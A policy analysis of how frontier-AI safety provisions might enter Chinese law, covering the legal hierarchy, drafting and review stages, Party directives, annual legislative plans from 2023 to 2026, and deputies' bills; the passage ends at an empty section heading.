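# How frontier AI safety enters China's legislative agenda

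## How a Chinese law is made and what a safety provision must pass through

As of December 2026, China's national legislature has not passed a comprehensive law on artificial intelligence (AI). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has issued binding rules on particular uses of AI, often jointly with other ministries.

Officials repeatedly promised faster work on AI legislation in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said that research on it would speed up within the year. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Between those dates, Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* reported that a vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, had spoken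 of comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported a similar pledge by an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, in July. The legislative session that closed on 6 November adopted several laws, but none on AI. Its only AI item was ratifying an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

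Such a law's effect on AI safety would depend largely on what it requires of developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A catastrophic-risk provision is a legal clause that addresses the risk of mass harm from AI, mainly through help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks or through loss of human control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. Its force depends on its wording and on the legal rank of the document that contains it, and both can change several times before a vote.

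### What each kind of rule can impose

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the country's legal instruments. Laws rank below the Constitution, and only the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, and its Standing Committee can pass them. The NPC has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets in full once a year. The Standing Committee has about 170 members, meets roughly every two months and passes most laws. Administrative regulations, issued by the State Council (China's cabinet), rank below laws, and the departmental rules of ministries rank below both. Technical standards and policy documents are outside this ranking, even when companies and officials follow them closely.

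Two further statutes determine what penalties and permission requirements each kind of rule can impose. The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) covers penalties that officials impose without a criminal trial: warnings, fines, confiscation, loss of a licence, closure of a business, and detention. The NPC Standing Committee's *Administrative Licensing Law of the People's Republic of China* (2003, amended in 2019) covers requirements to get official permission before doing something.

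| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Penalties it can create by itself | Can it create a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | All, including detention and criminal punishment | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | All administrative penalties except those restricting personal freedom | Yes, where no law governs the matter |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries | Warnings, notices of criticism, and fines under a ceiling that the State Council sets | No |
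| Technical standard | Standards bodies | None | No |
| Policy document | Party bodies, State Council, ministries | None | No, apart from a formal State Council decision |

The gap between the second and third rows is wide. A ministry may not add to companies' obligations unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds. Where no higher rule sets a penalty, a ministry's fines tend to be small. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家市场监督管理总局关于废止和修改部分部门规章的决定* (2025), which amends a rule on online trading, allows fines of up to 30,000 yuan for certain violations that no law or administrative regulation covers. A leading AI developer would hardly notice a fine of that size. The CAC also could not use its own rule to require a licence for training a frontier model.

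The State Council could set up a strict regime for frontier AI without a new law, because its regulations can create licences, let authorities order a business to close and set large fines. But only a law can create a crime or a penalty of detention. A law also binds every ministry, whereas departmental rules all have the same authority and the State Council has to step in when two of them conflict. Administrative regulations are the quicker route, and they may become more attractive now that revised procedures for making them have taken effect, on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) reports that the revised procedures speed up regulations that are urgent, narrow and largely uncontested. A rule on one frontier hazard might fit that description, but a comprehensive AI regulation would not.

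Opponents of a licence can also draw on the Licensing Law. Under it, officials need not create a licence where market competition, industry self-discipline or supervision after the fact would be enough. Drafters of a licensing clause must hold hearings or similar consultations and explain why the licence is necessary. But the law expressly allows licences for activities that directly concern state or public security, and it allows officials to approve important products by inspecting them against technical standards. A standard with no legal force of its own can gain some if a law makes meeting it a condition of permission.

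### Four strengths of a catastrophic-risk provision

A clause in a law can still be weak. The scale below ranks kinds of provision from weakest to strongest, with an invented sample clause for each.

1. Statement of principle: "The State attaches importance to preventing advanced AI from escaping human control."
2. Power to make rules: "The State Council's cyberspace department shall, with other departments, formulate measures for assessing the catastrophic risks of frontier models."
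3. Duty on developers: "Before releasing a frontier model, its developer shall test whether the model can give substantial help in making biological or chemical weapons, and shall report the results to the competent department."
4. Duty backed by penalties: the same testing duty, followed by "The competent department shall order a developer that omits the test to suspend the service, and may fine it up to five per cent of its turnover in the previous year."

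The first clause obliges no company to do anything. Later policy can still build on it, and it is easy for drafters to include, so it is a natural fallback when ministries disagree. The second clause also imposes no obligations on developers when the law takes effect, but it gives a ministry the legal grounds it would otherwise lack to add to companies' obligations. Its effect depends on the ministry that uses it.

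The third clause binds developers directly but sets no penalty, though one can be added later. When a law sets no penalty for breaching a duty, the Penalty Law allows the State Council to add one in an implementing regulation. The State Council must first consult widely, and it must give a written explanation to the body that passed the law. Local legislatures have a similar power, but the article on ministries gives ministries no such power. If the law does set a penalty, as in the fourth clause, lower rules may only fill in details within its range. A low maximum fine in the statute therefore also limits the fines regulators can impose later.

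### The word anquan

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It refers to crashes in the title of the Road Traffic Safety Law, and to attacks and leaks in "cybersecurity". Official slogans combine these meanings. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), the goal of "high-level security" in the current five-year plan includes food security (meaning supply), food safety, energy, data, supply chains and workplace accidents.

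In November, Wang promised to set *anquan* standards for the whole life cycle of AI. The wording Caixin reported could therefore cover tests of whether a model gives help with weapons, protection of training data from theft, or filters for content that the state forbids. Jiang's "dynamic balance" between development and *anquan*, as reported by TMTPost, is no more specific.

The ambiguity matters most in the middle of the scale. Suppose a law says that "providers shall carry out an *anquan* assessment before release". This would be a duty on developers, perhaps backed by a fine, but a company might meet it with only checks on political content and personal data. A clause counts as a catastrophic-risk provision only if it names a catastrophic hazard, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, or delegates to a rule or standard that does. The breadth of the word also has one advantage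 for safety advocates, because a regulator that later wanted to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities could read that requirement into an existing *anquan* duty without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

### From a plan to the cabinet's approval

A law usually begins as a title in a legislative plan. The Standing Committee works from a five-year plan and annual plans. Its professional staff, the Legislative Affairs Commission, drafts them. The Council of Chairpersons, the senior leaders who control the Standing Committee's agenda, approves them. The Ministry of Justice drafts the State Council's own annual plan and must coordinate it with the Standing Committee's. The Communist Party ranks above both bodies. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) calls for Party leadership at every stage and in every aspect of lawmaking.

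A plan shows the public which subjects have priority, but it reveals almost nothing about clauses and does not fix the timetable. By ADVANT Nctm's count, four of the 16 draft laws due for submission under the 2025 plan carried over into 2026. According to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), the law against cross-border corruption entered the five-year plan as a top-priority project in autumn 2023 and gained further standing from a Party decision in 2024, but the bill did not reach the Standing Committee until August 2026. It passed about ten weeks later, so most of the three years went into work that the public could not follow.

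Each drafting project has a lead drafter, most often a State Council agency, an NPC special committee or the Legislative Affairs Commission. NPC Observer's *FAQs* describe repeated rounds of consultation with other government bodies and private organisations, sometimes over years. The Legislation Law allows the NPC's own committees and staff to organise the drafting of comprehensive or fundamental laws. It also lets drafters bring in outside experts or commission a research institution to write the text. A safety clause is easiest to add at this stage because the lead drafter can simply write it in, but another ministry can also quietly have it removed.

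Ministries sometimes publish a draft for comment at this stage, but they don't have to, and a published draft may be out of date by the time a bill is submitted. State Council agencies released proposed changes to the Road Traffic Safety Law in 2015 and again in 2021. The 2021 text included a new provision on testing and marketing vehicles with automated driving functions. When the State Council submitted a bill in August 2026, NPC Observer could not tell from the public record how much of that draft remained in it. A frontier-AI clause in an early ministry draft could also be weakened before submission, and outsiders would see only the early draft and the eventual bill.

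The Ministry of Justice, which acts as the State Council's legal department, next reviews what other ministries send in. It also organises the drafting of important laws itself. The Legislation Law sets out the review procedure for administrative regulations, and bills that start in a ministry follow much the same procedure. The drafting ministry submits its text, an explanation and other parties' dissenting views on the main issues. The justice ministry then sends a revised draft and a report to the State Council. During this review, a disputed testing duty can be reduced to a power to make rules later, which lets the bill move forward while the ministries continue to argue about thresholds and who enforces them. The State Council submitted 60 bills to the Standing Committee between 2021 and 2025, according to Huanqiu.

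The State Council then approves the draft at an executive meeting. It approved the revision of the central bank law on 21 May 2026, and the bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, explained the revision to the Standing Committee at its first reading on 23 June, according to Xinhua's *China mulls revising central bank law to improve macro-prudential framework* (2026). In other cases the justice minister presents the bill, as He Rong did for the road traffic revision in August, according to 张's (2026) People's Daily report, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*.

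### Three readings and a vote

The Council of Chairpersons decides when a bill goes on the agenda, and it can advise the sponsor to rework a bill with major problems before submitting it. The process is easier to watch once the bill is on the agenda. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three separate sessions before voting. Two are enough if the parties largely agree, as with the corruption law, and one is enough for an emergency or for a narrow or amending bill that has broad agreement. A very contentious bill may need four or more.

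After a session discusses a bill, the legislature publishes the draft with an explanation and takes public comments for at least 30 days, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. This is most outsiders' first reliable look at the government's text. The NPC Constitution and Law Committee then works with the Legislative Affairs Commission to revise the draft in response to comments from legislators, ministries, experts and the public. NPC Observer's *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China’s National Legislature and Its “Invisible Legislators”* (2018) reports that much of the practical influence lies with the commission's staff of more than 200, who are unelected and work mostly out of public view.

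Each revised draft comes with a note on the main changes, and these notes are the best public evidence of what happens to a clause. One example is the NPC Constitution and Law Committee's *关于《中华人民共和国检察公益诉讼法（草案）》修改情况的说明* (2026), on a bill about lawsuits that prosecutors bring in the public interest. Some commenters wanted prosecutors to be able to sue over more subjects, others over fewer. The committee answered that the scope should follow the Party centre's decisions, the constitutional role of prosecutors and practical need, and then added two areas, one of them the rights of groups such as elderly and disabled people. The note shows what changed and roughly why, but it attributes the competing proposals only to "some" legislators, localities, departments and members of the public, so readers can't tell which ministry wanted what.

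The first gap between readings is usually the longest, typically four to ten months, because the Standing Committee's internal rules call for settling the major issues before the second reading. NPC Observer counted 51 bills that went through all three readings under the previous legislature, and they took about ten months on average from first reading to passage. If an AI bill arrived without a testing duty for frontier models, this first gap would be the best chance to add one. It is also when companies and ministries can push hardest against a duty already in the draft. Drafts do soften at this stage. The 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations, for example, was markedly milder than its earlier versions. But NPC Observer doubts that the Standing Committee still pushes back against the Party leadership as it once did, since it now has to seek the leadership's instructions on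 major issues.

A bill can change only days before the vote. On 4 November 2026 the Council of Chairpersons heard reports on proposed changes to several bills mid-session and sent the revised texts back to the members, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). The members voted two days later. Outsiders have no formal chance to comment on such late changes, and the surest way to find them is to compare the final law with the last published draft.

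A bill passes if a simple majority of all Standing Committee members vote for it. The Council of Chairpersons may first put a heavily disputed provision to a separate vote, so in principle the members could reject a frontier-AI clause and still pass the rest of the law. The Standing Committee has voted down only one bill in its history, an amendment to the Highway Law, and has shelved four others indefinitely, most recently in 2017. When a bill stalls for two years over serious disagreement, the Council of Chairpersons may end its deliberation. A safety clause that threatened to hold up an AI law would therefore probably be dropped from the draft well before the vote.

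Some laws go on to the full NPC, which the Constitution entrusts with "basic laws" on matters such as crime, civil affairs and state institutions. Wang promised "basic" AI legislation but used the word *jichuxing* (foundational) rather than the constitutional term, *jiben*, so the promise does not settle which body would vote. Whichever body votes, the president then signs an order to promulgate the law. NPC Observer notes that this is a formality because the president has no veto. The full text appears by the next morning.

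When a clause delegates the details, the decisive drafting starts only after the law is passed. If a law requires a state body to write a supporting regulation, the Legislation Law gives that body one year from the date the law takes effect, unless the law sets another deadline. The deadline applies to clauses that say a ministry "shall" make rules, so a late change to "may" would remove it. A body that misses the deadline must explain why to the Standing Committee, but the article setting the deadline specifies no other consequence.

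## From Party decisions to the annual legislative plans

Party leaders usually state in general terms what they want on a subject before any ministry drafts a law on it. Three texts issued between July 2024 and March 2026 contain most of what they have asked for on AI safety. The later texts give more detail on how the state should monitor and respond to risks. None of the three mentions loss of human control, help with biological weapons or any other catastrophic hazard, so officials drafting an AI law could include or omit such hazards without contradicting the Party.

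### What Party leaders have asked for

The Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on reform at its Third Plenum in July 2024. One clause called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word translated as "safety" is again *anquan*. The clause is in a paragraph on public safety, next to disaster response, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. This placement suggests that the drafters had large-scale harm in mind as well as forbidden content, but the clause doesn't specify which harms the oversight should prevent.

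They also left open what kind of rule it needed. On some other subjects, the same decision ordered a specific law, such as the law to promote the private economy that the Standing Committee passed in 2025. On AI it ordered only "systems", and ministries can create those through departmental rules and standards.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held a study session on AI. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, spoke of unprecedented risks and opportunities and asked officials to speed up work on laws, regulations, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. He also called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". These phrases are the closest the three texts come to mentioning extreme risk. A government needs emergency response mainly for serious incidents, and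 "controllable" can mean that people are able to correct or stop a system.

"Controllable" is also commonly used to mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers for a technology. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences uses the word in both senses in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars. Zhi speaks of AI that is trustworthy, reliable and controllable, and later of technology that is "independent and controllable". A drafter could therefore cite Xi's phrase in support of either a shutdown requirement or a domestic chip programme.

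The third text is the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the full NPC approved in March 2026. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter AI Safety in China, counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The previous plan referred only briefly to AI safety technology. The new one calls for managing risk over AI's whole life cycle, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", which is almost Xi's wording from the year before. It also calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, but its only examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The newsletter describes general wording as sensible in a document that has to last five years.

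The same plan refers to "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less dramatic idea. Either way, the planners mention it as something for China to develop. The clearest reference to human control during the March 2026 meetings came from Li Lecheng, the industry minister, who told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people", according to AI Safety in China.

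### How an instruction becomes a project

The Party's central leadership must approve the Standing Committee's five-year legislative plan, as NPC Observer (2023) explains. It must also approve the cabinet's annual plan. The State Council's General Office told ministries in *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) that the central leadership had agreed to that year's plan.

Party leaders can also add a project after the lists are out. In its 2025 plan, the Standing Committee promised to promptly list any project that the Party centre proposes. Each annual plan also has a clause, outside the numbered lists, that lets the Standing Committee schedule further bills to carry out Party decisions in certain fields. The 2026 plan added "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth driven by new technology, to these fields. The State Council also added it to its own open-ended category.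 An AI law would fit under either clause, so a decision by the Party leadership could bring one to a first reading at any time.

Without such a decision, a draft must first get past other parts of the government. The State Council's 2025 plan requires a drafting ministry to consult any other ministry whose duties the draft affects. If the draft divides powers among ministries or creates a licence, the drafting ministry needs the consent of the offices responsible for government structure and for administrative approvals. A clause requiring permission to release a frontier model would probably need both. For urgent projects that the Party centre values highly, the justice ministry can pool staff from several bodies and organise the drafting itself. It is also supposed to refer major disputes to a higher level so that they do not drag on.

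### What each tier commits anyone to

Both the legislature and the cabinet sort their projects into tiers. The Standing Committee released its current five-year plan in September 2023. NPC Observer (2023) counted 79 projects in its first category, 51 in its second and about a dozen topics in its third. No AI law was among the 130 projects in the first two categories.

| Plan | Tier | Commitment |
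|---|---|---|
| Standing Committee, five-year | Category I | Submit a draft within the term |
| | Category II | Submit a draft when it is ready |
| | Category III | Study the topic further |
| Standing Committee, annual | Continued review | Hold another reading this year |
| | First review | Hold a first reading this year |
| | Preparatory | Research and draft, with review "depending on circumstances" |
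| State Council, annual | For submission | A named ministry drafts, and the State Council aims to submit the bill this year |
| | Preparatory | Continue preparing, with no named ministry and no date |

Missing these targets carries no penalty, and a project can move down as well as up. The revision of the State Compensation Law, which covers payments to people whom officials have wronged, was a preparatory project in 2024. The Standing Committee scheduled its first reading for 2025 but moved it back to the preparatory tier in 2026.

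The Standing Committee's 2024 and 2025 plans suggest that a law in the preparatory tier usually does not get a first reading that year. Each plan named 22 such laws, with some laws in both. Three from the 2024 plan had a first reading before the year ended (national parks, maritime trade and fisheries), as did four from the 2025 plan (state-owned assets, medical insurance, Antarctica and trademarks). That is seven of 44 listings, or about one in six. Of the other 19 laws from 2024, nine moved up to the first-review tier in 2025 and ten stayed in the preparatory tier.

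The chances for AI are probably lower than one in six, because the Standing Committee still lists it as a subject rather than a named law. Finance is the best comparison. In 2024 the preparatory tier included research on a comprehensive law for the financial sector. A year later it had become a named Financial Law in the first-review tier, with four agencies drafting it, but it was still waiting for its first reading when the 2026 plan came out.

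Administrative regulations can move faster than laws from the same starting point in a plan. The State Council listed implementing regulations for the Value-Added Tax Law as preparatory in its 2025 plan and approved them on 19 December that year, according to ADVANT Nctm. If officials chose to regulate frontier AI by State Council regulation, a low place in the plan would therefore be a weaker guide to timing.

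### AI in the plans from 2023 to 2026

A draft AI law first appeared in the legislative plan that the State Council (2023) released on 6 June 2023. The State Council's annex to the plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists the law as a preparatory project. The annex names a drafting ministry for each of the 17 bills due for submission that year, but none for the preparatory projects. The State Council released its next plan on 9 May 2024, according to its *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024). The draft law was again a preparatory project, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

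In 2025 the State Council dropped the draft law from its list and put one sentence about AI legislation in the body of the plan, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. In 2026 it strengthened that sentence, but the plan's annex lists no AI law among the 14 bills for submission or the 28 in preparation. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) quotes the new sentence and translates the annex.

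| Year | Body | Wording on AI | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | State Council | 人工智能法草案 (draft AI law) | Preparatory list |
| 2024 | State Council | 人工智能法草案 (draft AI law) | Preparatory list |
| 2024 | Standing Committee | 人工智能健康发展 (healthy development of AI) | Preparatory list, as a subject for legislation |
| 2025 | State Council | 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 (advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI) | Body text only |
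| 2025 | Standing Committee | 人工智能健康发展 (healthy development of AI) | Preparatory list, as a subject for legislation |
| 2026 | State Council | 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法 (accelerate comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI) | Body text only |
| 2026 | Standing Committee | 人工智能健康发展 (healthy development of AI) | Preparatory list, as a subject for legislation |

"Healthy development" is a stock phrase for growth that the state keeps orderly. It allows for safety duties but does not require any. A chapter title in the Five-Year Plan similarly promises a "healthy and orderly" environment for digital development.

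The Standing Committee's wording on AI has not changed in three years, while the item next to it has gone from internet governance in 2024 to unlawful conduct online in 2025 and online abuse in 2026. The legislature seems to have narrowed down what it wants on that subject, but has given no sign of doing so on AI.

The State Council went further in 2026 and listed what it wants AI-related legislation to cover: data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network security, supply-chain security and important uses of AI. *Anquan* appears twice in this list, both times meaning security. Testing models for dangerous capabilities could come under algorithms or network security, but only if a drafter put it there.

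Leaders' speeches in March 2026 were no more definite. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, delivered on 9 March, the committee's chairman, Zhao Leji (2026), named more than two dozen laws that the legislature would write or revise that year. On AI, he promised only to "strengthen legislative research". According to *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025), the previous year's report contained a similar promise for AI, the digital economy and big data. In 2026 AI was the only sector Zhao named, and he linked it to new quality productive forces without mentioning its risks.

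Three days later Justice Minister He Rong did mention them. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that the minister spoke of guarding against potential risks and ensuring both development and security. But the pledge on AI was again for faster research, whereas He Rong promised regulations on airspace use within the year. The Standing Committee's leaders revised their annual plan on 20 April, after both speeches, and left AI in the preparatory tier. Both plans came out on 11 May, and Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) did not include AI among the year's main items.

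### Was the 2025 change a retreat?

When the State Council replaced "draft AI law" with "legislative work", it could have been giving up on a general law or just tidying up its wording. The best evidence for a retreat is that the State Council removed AI from the preparatory list but kept using the list, which still had 25 draft laws in 2025. The new wording was also looser, because "legislative work" can lead to a regulation as well as a law. The same plan similarly promised to advance legislation on outward investment, and in 2026 that project reappeared as a State Council regulation.

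On the other hand, the State Council had given up very little. It had never publicly assigned the draft law to a ministry, and preparatory projects can wait for years. A telecommunications law and a broadcasting law were on the preparatory list in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The pharmacists' law, listed right after the AI law in 2023, was missing in 2025 and returned in 2026. The 2025 wording also matched what the Standing Committee had used since 2024, and the justice ministry has to coordinate the two plans. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), written the day after the plan's release, took the middle position that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder".

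The State Council more likely lowered its expectations for AI legislation than abandoned it. It stopped promising a draft law but kept the subject in its plan. A year later it added the words "accelerate" and "comprehensive", and Wu Zeng, the vice-minister of justice, repeated the commitment in late May. But the State Council did not put the draft law back on its list, which would have been an easy way to show that it had revived the earlier plan. "Comprehensive legislation" could still mean an administrative regulation, which allows fewer penalties than a law.

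### Narrow rules first, or a general law now

Waiting had official support well before the wording changed. In July 2024, while the draft AI law was still in the State Council's plan, Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office gave a speech on how China should legislate. Geopolitechs published a summary and considers the speech close to an institutional position because the commission must approve such appearances.

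Wang proposed that officials and courts first extend existing law through interpretation, for example on the use of copyrighted works to train models. The State Council or local governments should then make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected vehicles. Legislators could address any remaining pressing problems by amending existing laws or passing "small, fast and nimble" legislation, meaning short rules on one subject. A general AI law should cover only questions common to the whole field and fit with existing laws on data, personal information and cybersecurity. Wang also suggested adjusting the criminal law to deal with serious abuse of AI.

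Little in the speech suggested support for a catastrophic-risk provision. Wang discussed intellectual property, liability, data protection, network security and ethics, and warned against exaggerating risks. The summary quotes Wang as saying that failure to develop is the greatest lack of *anquan*, which would make slowing AI down a security risk in itself. Wang also cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles and which critics blame for holding back the British car industry.

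Wang returned to the subject in a 2026 journal article. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes Wang's article as setting new priorities while staying close to the 2024 speech.

Zhi Zhenfeng made the fullest scholarly case for narrow rules first in the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. Zhi argues that narrow rules have already worked in areas such as generative AI and facial recognition. In Zhi's view, AI's uses differ so much between industries that separate rules can be more exact, whereas an all-encompassing law might end up as empty principles. National lawmakers could also learn from court cases and local experiments. Zhi thinks a general law should wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well the existing rules work.

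These conditions have no clear end point. AI systems keep changing, so an opponent of a general law could say in any year that lawmakers do not yet understand them well enough. Zhi does propose one change that could matter for frontier AI, which is to raise the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal rank over the next three to five years. A security assessment with that rank could carry heavier penalties, and if the text were broad enough, a regulator could use it to test for dangerous capabilities.

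Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, also praised the existing approach in the same interview. But Dai's proposal for AI legislation partly addresses Zhi's worry about empty principles. Dai would concentrate on a framework that sets out which values and interests the industry must take seriously, who decides each kind of question, and by what procedure. Lawmakers could write such a law without predicting the technology. On the report's four-level scale, though, it would mostly contain statements of principle and powers to make rules, and duties on frontier developers would have to come later.

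Dai would also set a "safety bottom line" and let companies experiment above it. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, translates this as "clear safety red lines". In international debates on AI safety, a red line is usually a specific thing that no AI system may do, such as copying itself without permission. The Chinese phrase is common in official writing, and Dai lists no forbidden capabilities.

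The main disagreement is about what lawmakers can learn by waiting. For most uses of AI, the argument for waiting is reasonable, because mistakes lead to complaints and lawsuits and a ministry can adjust its rules. The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, because lawmakers would be waiting for an attack to provide the evidence. Industry-specific rules also fit these risks badly, since a model capable of helping with an attack could do so through a search engine, a coding tool or a laboratory assistant.

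A short State Council regulation on testing frontier models could also fill that gap. It would be narrow in Wang's sense and could take effect sooner than a general law. It would also avoid bargaining over data rights, copyright and liability, any of which could delay a general law for reasons unrelated to safety. Supporters of a general law can reply that a frontier regulation is not on the State Council's list either, and that a large bill the leadership wants passed may be the best available way to enact a safety clause.

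Officials have treated comprehensive legislation and narrower lawmaking as compatible. The May briefing at which Wu Zeng promised comprehensive AI legislation also included praise for small and fast lawmaking, with examples as modest as rules on supplies for cruise ships, according to Huanqiu. Over the next year or two, China will most likely issue more rules on narrow topics while work on the comprehensive legislation continues.

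### What the end of the term in March 2028 implies

The current NPC's five-year term ends in March 2028, when a new Standing Committee takes over. Bills take about ten months on average from first reading to passage, so an AI bill would need its first reading by about April 2027 to pass before then. The law against cross-border corruption took only about ten weeks, so a first reading in autumn 2027 could still be early enough for a bill that the leadership wanted and the ministries had already agreed on. A general AI law with disputed duties for developers is unlikely to pass that quickly.

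The Standing Committee's plan for 2027 will therefore be the most informative so far. The committee's leaders approved each of the last three annual plans in principle in December, revised them in April and published them in the following weeks or months. If the 2027 plan still lists AI as a preparatory subject, an AI law is unlikely to pass within the term, although one could still be added under the clause for Party decisions. If the plan lists a named AI law for first review, the law could pass within the term, but there would be little time.

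A bill that had already had a reading would survive missing the date. Of the 35 projects that the new Standing Committee scheduled for review in its first year, 17 came from its predecessor, according to NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023). The Party's instructions will not lapse either, because the Five-Year Plan runs to 2030. But a project without a bill would have to compete for a place in a new five-year legislative plan. The present Standing Committee published its plan six months after taking office, so the next plan may not appear until autumn 2028.

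Existing forecasts do not clearly place an AI law before or after the handover to the next legislature. In July 2024 Geopolitechs expected no AI law for at least two or three years, and two years have now passed without one. Zhi's programme of three to five years mainly improves separate rules and, counted from July 2026, would end between 2029 and 2031. On that schedule the next legislature would pass the general law, after several more generations of frontier models had come into use.

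## What deputies' bills and suggestions can achieve

Deputies to the NPC can ask for a law that is missing from the legislative plans, or for changes to one that officials are already drafting. They have asked for AI legislation every year since the current term began in 2023. The replies included some drafting details that the plans had left out. But the requests have not visibly sped up the drafting, and few deputies have publicly raised anything close to catastrophic risk.

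### The life of a deputy bill

Deputies use a bill (*yi'an*) to ask the legislature itself to act, nearly always by passing or amending a law. Under the National People's Congress's rules of procedure (2021), a delegation or a group of at least 30 deputies can submit one. The Presidium, which runs the annual session, then decides whether to put the bill on the agenda.

Deputies' bills almost never reach the agenda of the annual NPC session at which they are introduced. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) found one exception in 45 years, a 1993 bill from the Guangdong delegation on preparing for Hong Kong's return to China. Officials settle the agenda well in advance, and many of the bills are not ready for a vote anyway. Deputies should "ideally" attach a draft text, but the rules do not require it. In 2021, the last year with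 figures, about half of the bills had one.

Deputies' bills go to the NPC's ten special committees, according to subject. Over the next four to six months, each committee asks the relevant ministries, Party bodies and other organisations for their views and talks to the sponsors, and it reports to the Standing Committee towards the end of the year. The legislature publishes a list of titles and sponsors but not the bills themselves, so these reports are the main official record of what deputies wanted, though they usually summarise a bill in a sentence or two.

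The reports can describe ministries' views more candidly than the notes on later drafts do. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2026), an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, gives the example of a proposed agricultural insurance law. The finance and agriculture ministries and a Party office on rural affairs called the law very necessary, while the financial regulator thought it was too early. A report on an AI bill could reveal a similar split over who should regulate frontier models.

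The committees have no fixed list of verdicts, but NPC Observer finds that most replies follow a pattern.

| Where the requested law stands | The committee's usual reply |
|---|---|
| Passed later the same year | The law already takes in some of the proposals |
| Under review by the Standing Committee | The Constitution and Law Committee will study the proposals and "actively" use them |
| Listed in a legislative plan | The drafters should study the bill and work faster |
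| Unlisted but worth pursuing | Officials should add it to a plan, or make proposals, in due course |
| Premature or unnecessary | Existing policy, lower-ranking rules or better enforcement can deal with the problem |

A committee can also address a request through a different law. According to *February 2025* (Changhao, 2025), in 2024 deputies proposed separate laws on environmental lawsuits and pollution insurance, and the Constitution and Law Committee answered that the planned environmental code would cover both.

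Legislators have already handled part of the AI question in this way, though not in reply to a deputy bill. In October 2025 Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, announced that a pending amendment to the Cybersecurity Law would include an article on AI, which drafters had added after the first reading (CCTV News, *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容*, 2025). Although the article only states principles, a committee could now cite it when telling deputies that existing law covers AI safety.

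### Suggestions and proposals from the advisory body

A deputy suggestion (*jianyi*) needs only one signature and can go to a ministry, a court or another state or Party body. The recipient must reply, but the reply does not start a legislative procedure. In 2025 deputies made 9,160 suggestions, and 211 organisations answered all of them on schedule, according to China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025). Under the NPC Standing Committee's plan for work with deputies, *全国人大常委会2026年度代表工作计划* (2026), the committee's leaders choose which topics get closer supervision. A suggestion on frontier AI would therefore get a reply, but would need the leaders' interest to get much more.

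Laws sometimes enter a plan after a deputy makes a suggestion about them. In 2023 the deputy Bamo Qubumo, a specialist in folk literature, made a suggestion about revising the law on intangible cultural heritage, and the revision later appeared in the second category of the five-year plan, as 朱 and 马 (2025) reported in Legal Daily. Judging by the suggestion's title, however, she was asking officials to act faster on an earlier call to "research and revise" the law.

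Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that meets at the same time as the NPC, submit proposals (*ti'an*) through a separate channel. They submitted 5,865 by the March 2026 deadline, and CPPCC staff accepted 5,005 for handling, according to People's Daily (2026). The responsible bodies must answer these too. But CPPCC members have no vote in the legislature and can't sign a deputy bill. This matters for AI because several of the technology executives who speak most openly about its dangers sit in the CPPCC.

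### Fewer bills, with more vetting

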